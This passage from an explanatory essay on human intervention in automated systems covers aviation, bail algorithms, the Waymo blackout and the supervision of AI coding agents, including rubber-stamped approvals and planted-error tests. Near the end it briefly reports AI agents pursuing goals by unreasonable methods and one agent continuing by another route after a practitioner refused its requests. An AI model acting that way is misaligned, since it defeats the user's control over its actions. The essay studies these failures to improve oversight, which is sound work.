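An operator who follows this rule will sometimes be right to wait even though an accident follows. Of the 100 runs heading for an accident in the example with two signs, 81 show both signs, 18 show one and 1 shows neither. The operator steps in on the 81, preventing about half of those accidents, and waits on the other 19, which all end in an accident. An investigator would find a warning sign in 18 of those 19 cases.

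A more cautious operator who stepped in after a single sign would prevent about nine more accidents and save 9,000. But a single sign also appears in about 198,000 ordinary runs, and stopping them all would cost nearly 2 million, about 220 times the amount saved.

That conclusion depends on the costs. If an accident cost a million instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.002 per cent, and stepping in after one sign would be right. Two people may agree about how likely an accident was but disagree about whether an operator should have stopped the machine, because they disagree about how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid an accident. That is a question for the organisation and the public more than for an operator in the middle of a shift.

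The operator's own costs can also differ from everyone else's. Suppose an operator expects a needless stop to bring a reprimand that feels as bad as a cost of 100. The operator's threshold for stopping then rises from 2 per cent to 17, and the operator will let many dangerous runs continue. An operator who expects blame for accidents but never for stops will stop too often.

### Unknown odds, little time and cheaper options

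Nobody has a record of ten million runs for an unanticipated situation, so the operator can't calculate p. The rule is still somewhat useful because the threshold depends only on how bad a needless stop and an accident would be, and on the operator's chance of success. An organisation can estimate these roughly in advance, and the operator then only has to judge whether the risk is above the threshold. A vague suspicion may be enough if a needless stop would do very little harm and an accident would be terrible, but the operator needs good evidence if the two are closer in severity.

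Even these estimates can be wrong when nobody understands the fault. The operator may be much less likely to prevent an accident than in training, which would raise the threshold. If the chance of success were 10 per cent instead of 50, the threshold would rise from about 2 per cent to about 9. Intervening can also cause an accident. If one needless intervention in 100 caused an accident as bad as the one the operator feared, the average cost of a needless intervention would rise from 10 to 20, and the threshold from about 2 per cent to 4. If one in ten did, the threshold would be 18 per cent.

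The rule also treats the decision as one the operator can make only once, but in practice the consequences of each choice change while the operator thinks. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an extreme case, in which an aircraft loses an engine while accelerating for take-off. Before each flight, the crew has a decision speed, V1. Below V1, they should stop on the runway. Above it, they should take off with the remaining engine power and then land. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

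Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an engine-failure alert during takeoff and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, the speed beyond which it is too late to abort safely. The computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate, because hesitation becomes more dangerous as the aircraft uses up the runway. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. A display that read "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would leave pilots less to interpret, but in an experiment Inagaki and two colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer.

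This is a good argument for letting a computer act in an emergency that designers understand well. It is weaker for unanticipated situations, because the computer's advantage at V1 comes from a rule that engineers worked out beforehand, and its speed doesn't help when it has no correct rule to follow.

An operator who does have time can often choose something between waiting and taking over. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent. The expected loss is 10 for waiting and 14.9 for stepping in, so the rule favours waiting. But suppose the operator can also pause the machine, at a loss of 1, and find out for certain whether an accident is coming. Pausing then has an expected loss of 6, made up of 1 for the pause and 5 for accidents that the operator recognises but still can't prevent. On these figures, pausing is the best choice at any risk between 0.2 and 90 per cent.

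Real checks are less reliable than this, and a pause may use up time that the operator needs. Still, a small, reversible step is valuable when the odds are unknown, because it lets the operator learn more before making a higher-stakes choice. The nurse who doubted her blood sugar readings took such a step when she asked for a laboratory test. An aircraft crew that suspects a problem during descent can circle at a safe height.

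### Authority to stop and authority to continue

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this authority only lets sailors put an aircraft into a safe state. They don't need to know what is happening elsewhere, because aborting a landing at sea conflicts with no other important goal.

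The rule explains why the Navy can let so many people stop a landing. A mistaken decision to continue can destroy an aircraft, while a mistaken decision to stop only means flying another circuit, so it matters little if some of the people with this power have poor judgement. When stopping by mistake does so much less harm than continuing by mistake, an organisation can reasonably let anyone stop the process and require much more knowledge and seniority to continue it over someone's objection.

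A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may escape one danger but fly into another, and cannot see enough of the traffic to judge which is worse. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be free to break off a landing. They would reduce the second danger in advance by changing landing and take-off procedures, building runways or moving traffic elsewhere. These measures would make a needless intervention less dangerous.

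Some researchers recommend that anyone in a hazardous organisation who notices a problem should take responsibility for it until someone else can solve it. Dulac and colleagues object that this suits organisations whose parts affect one another only slowly. In a tightly coupled system, several people who each act sensibly on what they can see may together cause an accident. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetable had all made decisions without knowing how those decisions would interact.

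People also often fail to use their authority to stop. Airlines commonly require pilots to abandon the landing and go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) reports that a Flight Safety Foundation analysis of 16 years of accident data found that crews did not go around in 97 per cent of unstable approaches. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, were the most common type of accident, and the Foundation considers the failure to go around their leading cause.

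The pilots' reluctance to go around is understandable. Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, so crews come to believe that continuing is safe, much as near misses reassured the people Dillon and Tinsley studied. Going around also has risks, since nearly all the crews observed doing it after an unstable approach exceeded some limit. But it usually takes only some fuel and a few minutes, whereas continuing could lead to the loss of the aircraft. If the airline fixes the threshold in advance, a busy crew does not have to weigh the two options a few hundred feet above the ground. A rule that crews ignore 97 per cent of the time does not achieve this, and the airline has to find out whether its pilots are misjudging the danger or its limits are too strict.

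### Breaking a procedure

Following the manual is sometimes dangerous. Leveson and colleagues write that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring instructions that were unsafe in the circumstances, and have caused accidents by ignoring instructions that were sound. They add that the information needed to tell these cases apart is usually available only in hindsight. Dulac and colleagues note that organisations praise operators for breaking a rule when the result is good and punish them when it is bad. Operators can also get into trouble by obeying, as at Three Mile Island, where they did what their training had taught them.

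In the Hudson landing, the captain successfully departed from procedure by starting the aircraft's auxiliary power unit almost immediately, although the checklist put this much later. The unit kept electricity flowing to the flight computers, which preserved the protection against flying at too steep an angle. The captain could be fairly confident in this decision because the checklist was written for a crew with time to work through it, which this crew plainly lacked at that height, and because starting the unit early could do little harm.

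The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows why other departures are more dangerous. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at night. Their collision avoidance systems coordinated with each other and advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see this advice, had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction while the Boeing's crew followed the system's advice, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, list the accident under the pilot's decision to follow the controller rather than the collision avoidance system.

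The Tupolev crew had contradictory guidance about which instruction to follow, so it is not entirely fair to say they broke a procedure. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller disagrees. Inagaki mentions that these systems sometimes give unnecessary advice and that pilots may disregard it when they are definitely sure it is wrong. But pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, and few can become that sure so quickly.

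An operator has the best case for breaking a procedure when they can identify a false assumption behind it and the alternative leads towards a safe state. The case is much weaker when other people or machines depend on the operator following it. The crew on the Hudson changed only what happened inside their own aircraft. The Tupolev's descent would have been a good way to avoid the Boeing if the Boeing had not also been descending, on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb.

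### The broken leg

Even with good values for every quantity in the rule, the operator has to judge whether this is one of the rare occasions when the machine is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

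The broken leg is a plain fact that strongly affects the outcome, and the formula cannot take it into account. Amazon's engineers were in a similar position when they switched off the load balancers' failover, because the software could not detect that its health reports were unreliable. A safety driver in a Waymo car who saw highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic would also know something important that the software had failed to recognise.

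Meehl thought people should rarely overrule formulas. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reverses ten of its answers. If the person picks the ten at random, nine were probably right and one wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 82. If the person has relevant information and the machine was wrong in seven of the ten, the number rises to 94. The person has to be right in more than half of the reversals to improve the results, which is difficult when the machine is usually right.

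### What happens when people overrule a machine

Judges in many American courts use an algorithm that predicts misconduct, such as failing to appear, to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial. They may overrule it, but it is hard to measure how well they do this because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method to estimate this in one American city, where chance largely determined which judge a defendant got.

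A study of bail hearings found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and appeared to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking recent events. Some cases therefore do justify an override, but most judges were unable to pick them out. The study measures only misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other reasons for releasing or detaining someone.

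Judges also responded to pressures unrelated to a defendant's risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct hardly changed.

A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that judges' decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright's interpretation is that a judge who releases someone against advice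 may expect more criticism if it goes badly than one who followed the advice. If operators of other automated systems think the same way, they may not step in even when they have good reason to, because an accident would then look like the machine's fault.

In a 2009 paper, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust the figures a computer produced. At three of the companies, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, probably because staff were too optimistic.

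This pattern roughly fits the broken-leg case. A forecaster who knows that a big customer is about to close has a reason to make a large change, whereas someone who changes a figure by 2 per cent may just feel that the computer needs correcting. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation far better than themselves felt that they were contributing too little, which may lead them to intervene more than necessary.

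How often people overrule a machine is a poor guide to how often they are right to do so. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 warnings that a prescribing system gave to doctors in American outpatient clinics. Doctors overrode 78 per cent of the warnings about patients' kidney function and 77 per cent of those about allergies. But reviewers considered only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92 per cent of the allergy overrides.

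An organisation could ask people who override a machine to write down, before the outcome is known, what information they have that the machine lacks. It could then compare the results of overrides based on a specific fact with the results of those based on general distrust. It should not forbid the second kind outright, because experts sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can explain it, as the experienced nurse did when she saw the baby's mottled skin. A person who can't name a missing fact could start with a reversible step, such as a pause or a second test.

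### Interrupting AI agents

AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) provide much larger records of intervention than courts or cockpits do. Most of the evidence is about agents that write code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can let it work without approval. They can also interrupt it at any time.

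New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

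Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. These cases seem closest to the broken-leg case, since the user often has information about the project that the agent lacks. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's model classified the reasons, and nobody measured whether the interruptions improved the result.

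An agent can also stop and ask for help, so the user does not have to notice the problem. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reached a less flattering conclusion from almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to make public. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Users also pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The two studies may have defined requests for clarification differently, and the programmers who shared their sessions were early adopters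 who may not be typical of Anthropic's users.

Users pushed back often but did not catch everything. They pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all of the code or only part of it. Yet code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent wrote it together. Unlike a misplaced button, which is easy to see, a security flaw has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

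Other users step in only after the agent has finished a first attempt. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 software changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent. People asked for no further work on 58 per cent of them. Project maintainers accepted 78 per cent of the changes on which someone had intervened and 62 per cent of the others. Most interventions were brief. People typically asked for a different approach, refined the requirements, or pointed out a bug or a misunderstanding.

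The 16-point difference does not prove that stepping in helped. Developers may have given feedback mainly on already promising work and abandoned hopeless attempts without comment. Some also needed to repeat the same correction, or had the agent restart the whole task.

Experienced users still find it hard to judge when and how to step in. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who had used coding agents for more than a year. These users often had trouble working out why an agent had failed and intervening at the right level, whether that meant correcting one step or changing the whole plan. Users also have to decide when to let the agent continue, so *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, measures how often people hand control back, as well as how often and how early they take it.

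For most coding work, the rule favours frequent intervention, because stopping an agent takes a few seconds and the user can usually undo what it has done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its service for software developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The threshold for intervening should be much lower for those actions. An agent's requests for help are least reliable in the unanticipated situations where users need them most, because a model can be confident and wrong about something new to it.

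Researchers could test interruptions of AI agents much more directly than they can test judges' decisions. When a user interrupts an agent, researchers could let a copy of the agent continue on an isolated computer and compare the two results. They would then know how often users had prevented a mistake and how often the agent would have been right.

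## What happens when a small team must back up many machines at once?

A programmer who supervises one coding agent can give it full attention, but one helper per driverless taxi would cost almost as much as a driver. Taxi companies instead keep a small team ready to answer requests from the cars. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff respond when a car sends a request and do not watch the cars. Whoever is free gives advice, which the car's software can use or reject.

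### Why sharing works on an ordinary day

If a thousand cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes a person 30 seconds to answer, they create 30,000 seconds of work an hour. One person can do 3,600 seconds of work in that time, so the requests keep about 8 people busy on average.

The company needs spare staff for busy moments. Call centres calculate how many with the Erlang C formula, which uses the number of staff and the average workload to give the chance that a caller has to wait. With 10 people on duty, about half of the cars' requests would wait, compared with only about one in 2,300 with 20 people.

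The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, meaning that a request from one car does not make a request from another more likely. Under that assumption, large peaks are rare. In this example, the number of cars needing an answer at any moment would usually be between 3 and 14.

A team large enough for ordinary demand can be far too small when many vehicles need help at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates that 19,072 people working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States if all of them drove themselves and each needed five minutes of a person's help once in 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. If they all needed help at once, the entire national workforce could serve only about one in eight of them, even with everyone on shift.

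### When every car has the same question

Now suppose something changes in the city and each of the thousand cars sends twelve requests for help an hour. Answering all 12,000 requests would take 100 people. A team of 20 can answer only 2,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 9,600 an hour.

If the cars stop while they wait, the backlog soon grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new questions. Half the fleet would be stopped in the street after about five minutes. The backlog levels off when 800 cars are stopped and 200 are still moving, because those 200 send 2,400 questions an hour, which is all the team can answer.

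| Requests per moving car per hour | People needed to keep up | Cars moving with a team of 20 | Average stop per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 992 | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 50 | 400 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 100 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 24 | 200 | 100 | 22½ minutes |

If each car sent twelve requests an hour, doubling the team to 40 would keep only 400 cars moving. An unfamiliar scene may also take longer to assess. If each answer took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the original team could keep only 100 cars moving.

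### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, as Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also send remote assistance a request to confirm that it can go.

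Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power outage in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections because they were designed to wait for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 PM and resumed most of the service the next day.

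Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted, so accounts that mention over 1,500 stalled taxis are counting stops rather than cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops.

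Three days later, Waymo said in its post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the cars had also got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog.

The backlog affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

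Each car had a correct response to a dark traffic signal, but the fleet had none for the situation in which hundreds of cars sent requests about dark signals at once. That situation was unanticipated, even though every part of it was familiar.

### Should Waymo have seen it coming?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began, and he worried about what would happen in an earthquake. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said the event was "not an edge case" because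 California often loses power.

Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, that they had worked during smaller power cuts, and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. This plausibly explains how a sensible rule became a hazard, because the same rule could create more work in a single hour as the fleet grew. A fleet of 50 cars that each sent twelve requests an hour would need only five people to answer them.

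Koopman's criticism of the timing may partly reflect hindsight, since the first five hours went smoothly and the utility predicted that power would return sooner than it did. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had delayed cancelling trips so that passengers could reach their destinations. But the company knew at the time that requests were rising, and it could have stopped accepting new passengers while it finished those trips. It took about 55 minutes to suspend the service. In the worked example, most of the fleet would have stopped long before that.

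Before Waymo published its own explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. They include a loss of wireless contact, cars rejecting the advice they received, and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Such a system could make delays far longer than a shortage of staff would. Smith noticed that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as an independent case will not find the right order. Waymo's account supports the overload explanation, but it does not establish how well the company managed the queue.

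Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. A single car waiting on a quiet street is usually harmless, but hundreds of stopped cars are a hazard in a city full of emergency vehicles.

Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo's team is large enough because they don't know how often its cars ask for help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 2.8 requests an hour from each of 3,000 cars. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies with automated vehicles, all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles make such requests. Waymo told the senator in a letter that it bases staffing on records of requests by city and time of day. Those records are a good guide to demand on ordinary days, but they include few citywide power cuts.

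By January 2026 Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It later told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and begun to rank problems by priority. It would not say how many people it had added. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) points out that a company can rent more computers within minutes but cannot add trained staff that quickly.

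The blackout setting deals with power cuts, but it will not help when something else causes a problem in every car at once. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

### When an extra check makes things less safe

Waymo's letter states that a car may ask for context even when it "can confidently proceed". Such a check takes a few seconds on an ordinary day and may catch a mistake, but under heavy load it causes much longer delays, mostly for other cars.

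Suppose that eleven of the twelve hourly requests in the example are precautionary, and only one comes from a car that cannot continue. The team of 20 would answer almost every necessary request immediately if there were no precautionary ones. Instead, a car blocking a fire station waits about 20 minutes behind cars that could have driven on.

The precautionary checks are worth the obstruction they cause only if they prevent collisions often enough. If one check in 100,000 prevents a collision, the 2,200 that the team answers each hour prevent one about every 45 hours, while 800 cars obstruct the streets the whole time, so dropping the checks would be safer. If one in 1,000 does, the checks prevent about two collisions an hour, and the company should keep them and take most of the cars off the road.

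The 7,000 dark signals don't show which case is closer to the truth. By the rule of three, 7,000 crossings without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in about 2,300. People may also have confirmed some of those crossings, so the software may not have handled all of them on its own.

The people who check automated systems can also introduce mistakes. The senator's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. An assistant with a long queue has less time to avoid such errors.

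### One person and many AI agents

People who supervise several AI agents face a similar shortage of attention, but it can be harder to see. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, asks for an approval that takes a minute to consider properly, and then continues. One person can keep 11 such agents going. With 22, more than half would be waiting at any moment, unless the person cut each decision to less than half a minute. Waiting agents delay the person's own work, so the person is strongly tempted to decide faster. A supervisor who approves everything has no backlog, so nothing appears to be wrong, whereas the cars' backlog was visible on the streets of San Francisco.

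In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents are very hard to supervise well. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and an agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also think that long use of agents erodes the skills supervision requires, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

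AI agents add a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described, because companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. This feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it as a whole. The paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The evidence on approval requests is more direct.

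### Do approvals still mean anything?

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. The same users do reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

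These rates make it possible to calculate how much an approval is worth. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous:

| Who reviews the commands | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands left per 100,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100 |
| A person early in a session | 17% | 83 |
| A person after 50 requests | 5% | 95 |
| The automated check | 89% | 11 |

On these figures, an approval late in a session is barely better than no review. Real users may do better, since the testers were not protecting their own code. Anthropic also benefits from an agent that interrupts people less. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that the automated check blocks. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the 89 per cent may not hold for harms the check's designers did not foresee.

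*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the company. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. They may have learned which of the agents' changes were safe to approve, or they may have approved them out of habit. Finding out which would require counting the faults in the code they approved.

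Some requests are hard for even a fully alert person to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

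### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Its models suggest that once reviewers tire, sending them every action is less safe than sending them a selection. Anthropic's rates can illustrate why. Suppose an agent issues 5,000 commands in a month, five of them dangerous. A user who must approve all 5,000 catches 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, or one every four months. Now suppose a filter sends the user only the 100 commands that look riskiest, including four of the five dangerous ones. A user who catches 17 per cent of those four stops about two dangerous commands every three months.

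Both results are poor, but the selection is almost three times better, and it remains better as long as the filter passes on at least 30 per cent of the dangerous commands. The filter may well pass on fewer in an unanticipated situation, because it has to detect danger before a person sees anything. Limiting the requests saves people's attention for the dangers that someone expected, but people see the unexpected ones only if the filter happens to flag them.

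Mitchell and colleagues propose a range of remedies:

- Agents could group related actions for a single review, and software could check whatever needs no judgement.
- Before an important action, the system could ask reviewers to record their own view first, or to say what evidence would change their minds.
- Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output.
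- Supervisors could plant known errors, called canaries, to measure whether reviewers still catch them.

Some of these measures compete for reviewers' time. If a question makes a reviewer think for two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the reviewer can handle only a quarter as many requests. Deliberately slowing reviewers down is therefore likely to help only if the number of requests falls first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the measures.

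Canaries seem the most useful of the proposals, because they let an organisation measure its reviewers' attention rather than guess at it. Anthropic's experiment was in effect one large canary test. If an organisation plants 20 dangerous requests and its reviewers approve 17, it can no longer count their approval as a serious safeguard. But whoever plants the errors has to think of them first, so canaries cannot measure how reviewers would handle something new.

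One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. The code reviewers did adapt with experience, but by approving more and commenting less.

### Leaving people the strangest failures

Many technology companies have engineers on call to deal with computer failures, as Amazon did on the night of its outage. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to have AI agents respond to every alarm first. The agents would investigate, fix what they could, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane has founded a company based on the idea.

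Agents can spare engineers from being woken at night by routine problems such as a full disk. Suppose five engineers share 100 alarms a month, or 20 each. If agents resolve 95 of them, each engineer handles one a month and can give it far more attention. But that alarm will be one the agents couldn't resolve, an extreme form of the leftover tasks Bainbridge described. The engineer will also lose the 19 ordinary cases from which they used to learn how the system normally behaves.

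Hochstein worries most that the agents will not hand over to people in time. They may try to repair a failure they don't understand, make it worse, and try again. The people who eventually step in would have to work out the original fault and the effects of every attempted repair, perhaps while the agents kept making changes. He bases this worry partly on security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals by methods no reasonable colleague would have used.

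This is a prediction, but Amazon's engineers have already had to switch off a much simpler system, an automatic failover that was making their outage worse. An agent may be harder to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, describes a practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

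## How should automated controllers be designed for situations nobody foresaw?

An operator who wants to stop a machine depends on its designers' earlier decisions about what the operator can see, how much the controller can do before anyone reacts, and whether the system has a safe state to enter. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA can reveal some dangerous situations in advance, and varied training can prepare people for others, but designers also need measures for situations where neither helps. Most of these measures are based on conditions that must stay true for the system to be safe, which engineers can often state even when they can't list every cause of an accident.

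### Making failure visible

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way. This conflicts with "graceful degradation", which engineers usually admire. A system that degrades gracefully keeps working, though a little less well, when it loses a part.

One small failure in Amazon's 2025 outage did more harm because it was less obvious than a complete loss of response. According to AWS, its support website looked up customers' accounts in a separate subsystem, and AWS had designed the website to bypass that subsystem if a request failed. During the outage the subsystem returned invalid answers, so the website did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

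Designers can partly avoid the conflict between the two aims, because a system can reduce its service gradually and still report the problem at once. A controller's own effort is often the first thing to change, so it can be used to trigger an early alert. In the earlier example of the leaking tank, the pump could keep supplying the plant and alert the operator when it had used half its spare capacity. With demand at its usual 60 litres a minute, the alert would come at minute 20, twenty minutes before the water level moved.

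Showing operators how hard a controller is working may not be enough. On 19 February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The wheel was in front of the pilots, but they were concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone survived. With an alert about the wheel's position, the pilots could have learned earlier how hard the autopilot was working.

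Every such alert is one more for operators to judge. If a plant has 200 controllers and each gives one false alert a month, the operators get almost seven false alerts a day. The method also gives no warning of a fault that appears suddenly, or one that a controller does not have to work against. Even when a controller is visibly having difficulty, an alert may not reveal what is about to go wrong. Amazon's delayed Enactor had to retry several updates just before the outage, but the addresses then vanished all at once.

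### Showing what must stay true

Designers of control rooms often decide what to display by listing possible events and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method cannot cover events that nobody listed. Their alternative, ecological interface design, starts with the constraints that hold when the system works properly. Some come from physical laws and others from the system's purpose or the way engineers built it. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints, so an operator who can see all the relevant ones has a chance of detecting a fault nobody has imagined.

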